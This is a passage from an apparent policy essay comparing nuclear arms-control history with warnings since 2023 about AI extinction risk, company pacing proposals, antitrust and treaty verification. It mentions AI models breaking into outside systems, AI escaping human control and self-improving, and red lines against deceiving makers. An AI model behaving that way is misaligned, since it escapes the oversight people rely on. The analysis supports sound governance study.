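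None of this would have helped if the leader had not wanted to listen. Sakharov had access to Khrushchev but could not persuade him to hold fewer large tests. The same system that gave Velikhov his opportunity imprisoned Brodsky. It was also bad at catching mistakes. Everyone kept quoting Aleksandrov's 1983 figures after Stenchikov had corrected them, and no Soviet newspaper would ask why.

Policies made this way were easy to reverse. Gorbachev had stopped the tests on his own initiative, and in February 1987 he let them resume because Washington had not joined him. American supporters of a test ban used the monitoring results to press their case in Congress, which in October 1992 passed a law phasing out American tests as long as other countries also refrained from testing. This took six years longer than Velikhov had needed to get the monitors installed, but a president could not undo the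 law alone.

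## Warnings of human extinction from AI since 2023

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Its signatories include Alan Robock, whose models helped to revive research on nuclear winter in 2007. The main fear behind the statement was that companies would one day build systems more capable than people, and that such a system might pursue goals its makers had not intended and they might be unable to stop it.

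### The extinction statement

Six months before the extinction statement, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write fluently on almost any subject. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). The companies did not pause. The extinction statement contained no specific request, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it.

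More than 350 people signed the statement. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included professors at Chinese universities; Ted Lieu, a serving US congressman; and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. The leaders of Meta did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun, a Meta scientist who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

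The organisers made the nuclear comparison themselves. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb was built. He said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should put the same effort into reducing the risks of AI.

In a short preamble, the Center explained that people can struggle to voice concerns about the most severe risks of AI. It hoped to "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion" and to create "common knowledge", meaning that people who share a worry know that others share it too. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of sounding foolish could now point to Hinton and Bengio.

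The statement could give officials political cover in much the same way. After 30 May, a minister who mentioned extinction could cite both the field's most famous scientists and the heads of its biggest companies. This probably made the subject easier to raise, but some officials had already raised it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, noted on the day of the statement that 10 Downing Street had invoked the risk and that a White House strategy document mentioned it.

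### What the critics said

The philosopher Seth Lazar and two co-authors accepted that recent progress might have made it more likely that some future AI would "go rogue" and kill everyone, but they denied that preventing this should be a global priority. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help was far more likely to do anything a rogue AI might do, and to do it much sooner.

They also distrusted the executives who had signed. They argued that the greatest danger from a new technology usually comes from the people who control it and use it to gain power and wealth. They thought the rules these executives proposed against rogue AI would strengthen the executives' own position, and that the executives wanted to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". DW's report gives this suspicion some support. Altman had often called for regulation, but he threatened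 to leave Europe when the European Union drafted some, and then partly withdrew the threat.

Lazar and colleagues then asked how soon the signatories expected the danger. If the signatories thought that current systems or their immediate successors might wipe out humanity, the executives should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the danger was a long way off and depended on an unforeseen scientific advance, as Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories believed, society should deal first with more urgent harms, such as growing inequality and the loss of individual and collective freedom.

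This leaves out a third possibility, that a danger may be years away and take years to prepare for. Hendrycks made that point when he recalled that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. The claim that the danger was distant has also become less plausible, since the British government's AI experts warned in November 2026 that AI might soon escape human control. The objection about power remains as strong as it was, because the same few companies still lead the field.

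Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has taught many people machine learning, wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He worried about bias, inaccurate answers, lost jobs and concentrated power, but thought that AI did far more good than harm. He cited Chris Manning, another AI researcher, who believed that a quiet majority in the field did not share the fear of extinction. Because he respected Hinton and Bengio, Ng promised to talk to people who took the risk seriously and report back.

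Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, thought that the signatories meant well but had offered "no tangible scenario" for how extinction might occur. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, he complained that this left the public with a general sense of alarm and nothing to do about it. The complaint is fair to the statement but less fair to signatories such as Bengio, who, according to DW, described four ways in which an AI could come to act against human interests. Somebody might order it to do harm, its makers might specify its goal badly, it might adopt a dangerous intermediate step as a goal of its own, or competition among AI systems might favour the more selfish ones. These explain why an AI might turn against people, but not how it could kill all of them.

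A team at the RAND Corporation, which had studied nuclear strategy during the Cold War, later took up that question. One of its scientists writes in Scientific American that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. The team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. It found no scenario that would definitely end in extinction, but could not rule extinction out. Russell had attributed much the same modest claim to his experts in 1955.

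The computer security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but within days he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and the headlines surprised him. The long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that many experts wanted governments to take the dangers of AI seriously, but weaker evidence that they all expected those dangers to include extinction.

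### Talks with Chinese scientists, and new appeals

The closest counterpart to the early Pugwash meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its leading figures include Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The group first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house.

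Participants at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed red lines for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. The participants recalled that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped to prevent a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. At later meetings, in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, they called for research on verification and for governments to agree on limits that each could check.

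It is hard to tell whether these talks influenced either government. American and Chinese officials held their own meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was much narrower than what the scientists had proposed, and neither president publicly credited them with it.

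On 22 September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton and Bengio signed both appeals. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign the call for a ban. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on a ban or on red lines.

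In 2026 many warnings came from inside the AI companies. In January Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. In July 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter. In September Amodei called for slower development, and Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced systems. Anthropic also warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

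### What governments did

Officials quickly began to talk about extinction, which is a response at the first level of the scale. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England that November and declared that the most capable AI might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

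Britain also provides the strongest example of the second level, commissioning studies. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, whose staff test the companies' most advanced models. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, which implies that Britain spends around $80 million. The Bletchley summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio.

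The extinction statement may have hastened these steps. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit eight days after the statement appeared. But he had already discussed existential threats with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at a meeting on 24 May. He may well have held a summit anyway, though the statement made it easier to explain why one was needed.

American policy was less stable. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In September 2026 Trump dismissed the need for international guardrails, posting that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He told the UN that month that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety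 should be an issue for governments*.

Yet a few days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and a direct channel for dealing with AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The agreement is a response at the third level at most, because the two governments agreed to talk but accepted no limits.

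Amodei had called for coordination with China about two weeks earlier, but diplomats had probably begun preparing for the visit before that. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) also reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is voluntary and its parties are companies, so it does not belong at the fourth level with the arms control treaties. Basu describes it as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures in which AI models hacked into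 outside systems. Those incidents may well have contributed more to the accord than any warning of extinction did. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Some domestic laws do bind the companies. Since 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. A California law from the same year requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The warnings cannot fully explain the European law, because the Commission proposed it in 2021. No government has signed a treaty that limits how capable an AI system may be.

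On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the most forceful official warning so far. He told a committee of MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point" and quoted from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes part of the exchange. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It said that how far the process would go was highly uncertain, including whether AI might build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement).

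Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also promised to use Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Its signatories would agree that people must be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts must be able to check developers' work. He hopes leaders will sign it in November 2027. In this case, officials had set up a body to study the danger, and three years later its findings were helping to shape the government's negotiating position.

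### The companies' proposals of November 2026

On the day Burnham spoke, the heads of two leading companies proposed limits on their own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would control the overall pace of development.

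Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its makers intend). It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the field before using it in research on more capable ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits were great, and that AI could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

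Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limit could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They preferred no superintelligence to one that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

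They suggested perplexity as the measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5. An agreed limit would be a score that no company could go below without showing that it had adequate safeguards.

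Some people who fear extinction thought Amodei's plan was much too weak. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slower development. Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so in Lifland's view the United States could not slow down for long enough without an agreement with China. Lifland wanted a pause as soon as possible, followed by an intense effort to negotiate that agreement.

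Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was encouraging its rivals to race by trying to stay ahead of them, though he supported Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress. He also noted that Amodei had endorsed three specific bills. Amodei presented these as ways to hold back China, so American companies would not have to slow down even if Congress passed all three.

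By 5 December no government had adopted either company's plan. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before he appeared in Parliament. His guardrails overlap with Amodei's proposals on testing and openness, but they include neither a speed limit nor a cap on AI's capabilities. Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington and that the balance of power there would shift, but so far the states had led in regulating AI.

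## Where the nuclear precedents fit AI and where they do not

Writers on AI policy often borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Some critics Hatz cites think AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to be useful, since nuclear weapons are one narrow class of weapon and AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that the comparison is worth making even where the likeness is poor, because nuclear history offers concepts such as deterrence, examples of failed policies, and precedents that make bold proposals respectable.

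That is a fair defence of studying the history, but how closely the two cases resemble each other still matters for predicting whether AI warnings will move officials as some nuclear warnings did. The seismometers in Kazakhstan are a weak precedent if nobody can build an equivalent for data centres.

The table compares AI with three cases in which governments changed their policy, and with nuclear winter in Washington, where the government did not.

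| | Test ban, 1963 | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Soviet monitors, 1986 | Nuclear winter in Washington | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had people observed the harm? | Yes, fallout in milk and teeth | Hiroshima, but the danger of defences was an argument | Little, since tests were underground | No | Break-ins by AI models, nothing close to extinction |
| Who gave the warning or advice? | Outside scientists and official advisers | Science advisers and academics | A Soviet adviser and American academics | Academic and government scientists | Academics, company heads and employees |
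| Who owned the technology? | States | States | States | States | Mostly companies |
| What was the request? | Stop tests | Limit missile defences | Admit foreign seismologists | Cut to 500–2,000 warheads | Anything from "a global priority" to a ban |
| Could others check compliance? | Yes, from abroad | Yes, by satellite | The request was itself a check | With difficulty | Partly, with tools not yet built |
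| Did experts agree? | Not on how many people fallout would harm | Largely, in the United States | Not on how easily a country could cheat | On the danger more than its size | No |
| Was there a channel to the rival? | Pugwash and leaders' letters | A study group, then official talks | Friendships between scientists | Scientific exchanges | Scientists' dialogues and new official talks |
| Did leaders want an agreement? | Yes | Yes | Gorbachev did | Not for the cuts Sagan wanted | Some do, but Trump has resisted limits |
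| How fast did the technology move? | Over years | Over years | Over years | Over years | Over months |

A campaign could meet some of the conditions in the table and still fail. Sagan made a precise request and had good contacts in Moscow, but American forces and war plans did not change. In each of the three successes, a leader already wanted some agreement, and the other side could check whether the demand had been met. Four well-known cases cannot prove that these two conditions decided the outcome, but they are a reason to examine both conditions especially closely for AI.

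### Evidence of harm and agreement among experts

By 1963 most people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and scientists had measured fallout in children's teeth, but nobody has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe. Zaidi and Dafoe give this difference as one reason the bomb is a poor guide to later technologies, which may do no visible harm before governments have to decide how to control them. They add that the risk of an AI accident is subtler and more theoretical than the risk from a bomb, and can sound far-fetched.

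Still, there is some evidence that AI models can be dangerous. They have broken into outside systems, and researchers can test a model for dangerous behaviour before its release, whereas nobody could burn a thousand cities to test the TTAPS results. But this evidence is less direct than the strontium-90 in a child's tooth, which was a small dose of what people feared in larger doses. To get from a break-in to extinction, one has to assume that later systems will be far more capable, will resist being stopped, and will find a way to kill everyone.

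The visible harm at Hiroshima did less for arms control than some comparisons with AI suggest. Several works in Hatz's review contrast today's disagreement about AI with a unified response to Hiroshima. People agreed in 1945 that the bomb was terrible, but within a year Washington and Moscow had proposed incompatible plans for controlling it, and both continued their bomb programs.

In *Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Stanford researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. They objected to the 2023 extinction statement because they thought it equated AI with the sudden, total destruction of a nuclear attack. That image dates from the early Cold War, and they blamed the all-or-nothing thinking behind it for some of the most dangerous turns in the arms race. They preferred to see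 AI as a disturbance of global systems whose uncertain effects set off others. As examples already under way, they cited disinformation that sows distrust, algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken democratic debate.

They are right about the kind of evidence involved, since AI extinction, like nuclear winter, is inferred rather than observed. Their argument is weaker as a criticism of the statement, because the signatories put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority and did not say that the disaster would be sudden. AI extinction also differs from nuclear winter in two ways. A nuclear winter can begin only after a nuclear war, so everybody knows which event to prevent, whereas a gradual loss of trust or control may have no such starting point. And the TTAPS scientists gave amounts of smoke and falls in temperature, so a critic could say which figure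 was wrong, as the Los Alamos team later did with the smoke from a burning city. No comparable calculation exists for extinction by AI, so the AI warnings are harder to check than the nuclear winter studies were.

Governments can act while experts disagree. Pauling and Teller never agreed on how many people fallout would kill, but the test ban went ahead because nobody seriously disputed that the tests were putting strontium-90 into milk, and many parents thought that was reason enough to stop them. The dispute over AI goes deeper, since researchers as eminent as Andrew Ng cannot see how the technology would cause extinction at all. But sceptics and believers may be able to agree on narrower points. Lazar and colleagues, who denied that extinction was an urgent priority, also wanted institutions that would reduce present harms and prepare for new ones, and they asked whether a democratic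 majority anywhere wanted god-like AI built. A government can probably find enough agreement to require outside testing of AI models, but it would have to defend a ban on superintelligence against a good part of the field.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or a striking experimental result might turn a disputed view into a consensus. They cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a great enough threat can bring rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. The test ban talks only partly support this. The crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev want an agreement, and they moved closer on inspections that winter, but they never agreed on how many to allow. The treaty they eventually signed left out the tests they could not agree how to police.

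### Warnings from companies that sell the technology

Several of the people with the most to gain from AI have been among the most vocal in warning about it, whereas few of the scientists who warned about nuclear weapons had a commercial interest in them. Some, such as Oppenheimer and Sakharov, had built the weapons, but they did not own them and could not profit from rules that kept competitors out. The people with the greatest institutional stake in nuclear weapons, such as Lewis Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission and Teller at Livermore, mostly played down the danger.

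This could be a reason to believe them. Company heads see unreleased models before anyone else, and businesses do not usually tell investors that their product might end civilisation. Anthropic presumably also gave something up by delaying the training of its next model. But a rich company can bear the cost of regulation more easily than a small competitor, and a warning that a product may soon surpass humanity also advertises it.

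By September 2026 this suspicion had reached the American government. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from that law while lobbying for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he called this his personal opinion and named no company. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The signatures of company heads, which had given officials some political cover for talking about extinction in 2023, now gave other officials a reason to dismiss the subject, much as Sagan's campaign against the arms race had given people who disliked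 his conclusions a reason to dismiss them.

The conflict of interest is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Without company heads and employees, the list of signatories would still include Hinton, Bengio and many academics. The conflict matters much more in judging the remedies. A limit on development speed that applied to every leading developer would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI too, so such a proposal from either company deserves a hearing. Rules that mainly hold back Chinese companies or small newcomers deserve less trust, whoever else supports them.

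The Baruch Plan is a nuclear precedent for a remedy that suited the people proposing it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They infer that rivals will consider an AI agreement unfair if it locks in one country's lead. Stalin would probably have refused a fairer plan too, because his own bomb programme was already under way. But the lesson for AI still holds, because a country that is behind has an obvious reason to reject a freeze.

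### Private ownership

In 1958 Khrushchev and Eisenhower could each stop their country's nuclear tests by giving an order, but governments do not own the leading AI models. Zaidi and Dafoe expect private companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. They also point out that AI already has great economic value, whereas nobody in the 1940s knew what nuclear energy would be worth. Investors and customers would therefore lose something immediately if AI were limited, while very few voters lost anything when the atmospheric tests stopped.

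"Irrespective" is too strong, because governments can license, fine and close companies, and the European Union already imposes duties on the makers of the largest models. Private ownership may even make restraint easier in one way, because a government that restricts a company does not have to overcome its own armed forces. Kennedy had to promise the Joint Chiefs more underground tests before they would accept the 1963 treaty. This advantage may not hold if a government has come to regard the company as a weapon against a rival, which is increasingly how people in the United States and China talk about AI.

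### The antitrust obstacle

Private ownership creates another difficulty, which did not arise in the nuclear cases. Companies that agree with each other to limit their products may be breaking the law, whereas governments can agree to limit their weapons by treaty.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. A joint test for dangerous behaviour would probably be easy to defend, since AI companies could still compete to build the best model that passed. An agreement to delay the release of better models would be harder to defend, because its purpose is to reduce competition.

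On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, and that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed his proposals the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

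Buist v. Anthropic is unusual because the plaintiffs rely on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret meetings. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports their claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. For confirmation, they point to a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew such coordination was legally risky, and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption as proof of intent. They want an injunction and triple damages.

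The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding the pace among themselves, but not to their asking for regulation or for an exemption. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies governed its safety. Both sides could agree with much of the extinction statement.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected answers from a group of antitrust specialists it describes as politically diverse. Most of them opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against competition,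 citing a case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' defence that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) was blunter and called the request for an exemption "a ruse". The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. He may well be right about shared tests and standards, but joint safety work would not necessarily slow developers down. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

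The lawsuit bears most directly on the proposal Altman and Greg Brockman made in November, under which companies would agree among themselves how capable their models may become. It matters much less for Amodei's plan for legislation, because companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other. Antitrust law therefore gives the companies a reason to rely on governments to set limits. Since an act of Congress would not bind companies in China, limits that covered them too would require something like arms control.

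### What an agreement would limit

The nuclear requests that succeeded relied on distinctions that were easy to see, such as whether a test was in the atmosphere or underground, or whether an interceptor was around the capital or elsewhere. Hickey's study of the 1987 missile treaty, cited by Hatz, finds that future verification of AI will depend on whether people can tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. This is difficult because the same chips, and often the same model, can help design a medicine or a weapon.

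One answer is to limit only military uses of AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes nuclear arms control as its main model, partly because the risks are on a similar scale and partly because people in AI already have some intuition about nuclear deterrence. The second reason makes the model easier to explain but no more accurate. A military agreement would be closer to the treaties of 1963 and 1972 than a limit on AI in general, and Presidents Biden and Xi reached a small one in 2024 on decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a military agreement would not cover a commercial laboratory losing control of its own model, which is the main fear behind the extinction statement.

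The requests have become more specific since 2023, with companies and scientists proposing speed limits, red lines and caps on a measured score. Sagan's failure shows that a number alone is not enough to persuade people, particularly when critics can dispute how it relates to the danger. The same objection applies to a cap on perplexity, since nobody has shown at what score a model becomes uncontrollable.

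### Checking compliance

Zaidi and Dafoe thought nuclear activity was much easier to verify than AI. A bomb test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and a satellite can photograph a missile silo. An AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone who obtains a copy can store it on ordinary drives.

Chips are more promising because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones, few companies can make them, and they are physical objects that inspectors can count. According to Hatz, researchers often compare them to the uranium that nuclear inspectors track. One of the studies making this comparison, by Sastry and colleagues, also explains where it fails. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and there is no nuclear equivalent of releasing a finished model's weights for everyone to copy.

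Baker and colleagues have worked out in some detail how two suspicious governments might check each other. They consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Each government would declare what its chips were doing, and the other would need to know that the declarations were true and that no chips were working in secret. They propose six layers of checks:

1. Security features in the chips could record what the chips compute.
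2. Devices that both sides have examined could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors could measure electricity use and other physical signals, while separate trusted computers repeat part of the declared work to see whether it matches.
4. Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors could interview employees.
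6. Each country's intelligence agencies could go on spying, as they did in the Cold War.

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. If each of the six had an even chance of catching a violation, and all worked independently, a cheat would escape them all one time in 64. But the first three still need a good deal of research, and Baker and colleagues think states could probably evade them until it is done. With only the last three, a cheat would escape one time in eight. That figure still assumes the layers fail independently, which they may not, because if everyone in a secret project is loyal, nobody will blow the whistle or confess in an interview.

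The second and third layers resemble the Pugwash black boxes of 1962. Just as Khrushchev objected to inspectors, a government or company today may fear that outsiders who examine its chips will steal its model. Baker and colleagues therefore want devices that reveal whether a rule was broken without revealing the model. They also warn that badly designed monitoring could concentrate information and power with whoever ran it. Hatz reports Ding's finding, from a history of American help with nuclear safety in Russia and China, that the more complex the technology was, the more trust the two sides needed before they could share it.

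Hidden chips would make an AI agreement hard to verify, much as unidentified earthquakes did for a nuclear test ban. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because searching for rogue data centres looks difficult. Tracking would work best if it started early, because inspectors can follow a chip from the factory much more easily than they can find one sold years ago.

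Another danger is limiting whatever is easiest to count. After the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile. A limit on chips or computing power could encourage a similar response. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, a model that initially required 32 times the legal limit would just fit within it after five years. Baker and colleagues accept that showing that somebody obeyed a technical rule does not show that the rule made anyone safer.

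Even so, AI may be no worse off here than nuclear testing was in 1958, when governments had barely begun to study how to tell a small bomb from an earthquake. In another study in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker (2023) argues that if governments prepare in advance, the problems of verifying an AI treaty could shrink to a level that arms control has handled before. That is plausible for very large training runs. But narrowing the dispute over underground tests took years of work on seismology, and nobody has built or tried to defeat many of the devices that Baker and colleagues describe.

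### Channels to the rival, and leaders who want an agreement

Chinese and American AI researchers have many more ways to meet than Soviet and American scientists had in 1957, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that the great powers now know far more about each other than they did in the 1940s. In 2021 they also thought that today's powers had less incompatible economic systems, and so less reason to see every gain by the other as a loss. The private dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists started with these advantages over Pugwash, but it is less clear who the participants report to. Millionshchikov and Velikhov could put an argument before the Soviet leadership, and there is little evidence that anyone in the AI talks has done the same in Beijing or Washington.

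The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk directly about AI. In September 2026 they held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at a summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a further dialogue, set up a channel for AI incidents, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu (2026) reports these agreements in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* but sees no major breakthrough. The incident channel is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than a treaty, because it helps the two governments manage an accident but does not stop either from building anything.

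According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's name for the technology. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still called it artificial intelligence. The difference may be trivial, but the ABM talks became productive only after both sides had learned to discuss strategic stability in roughly the same terms. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability would mean for AI.

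A country that can destroy its enemy after absorbing a nuclear first strike gains little from more warheads, so it can more easily accept a limit on them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A leader who agrees with them has a reason to keep developing more capable AI and to suspect that the rival is doing the same.

Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to supply the stability that AI competition lacks. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power refrains from seeking dominance through superintelligence because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt. The proposal borrows from nuclear deterrence but may be less stable, because sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, whereas retaliation could deter a nuclear attack even if it came afterwards. Each side would be tempted to attack early and to hide and protect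 its own data centres, much as opponents of missile defence warned in the 1960s.

If an advanced AI might escape the control of whoever builds it, each country also has a selfish reason to stop developing it, whatever the other does. Nuclear winter gave the superpowers a similar reason for restraint, since a massive strike could have frozen the country that launched it. Neither government is known to have changed its war plans as a result. Leaders would probably have to be fairly sure of the danger before it outweighed their fear of falling behind.

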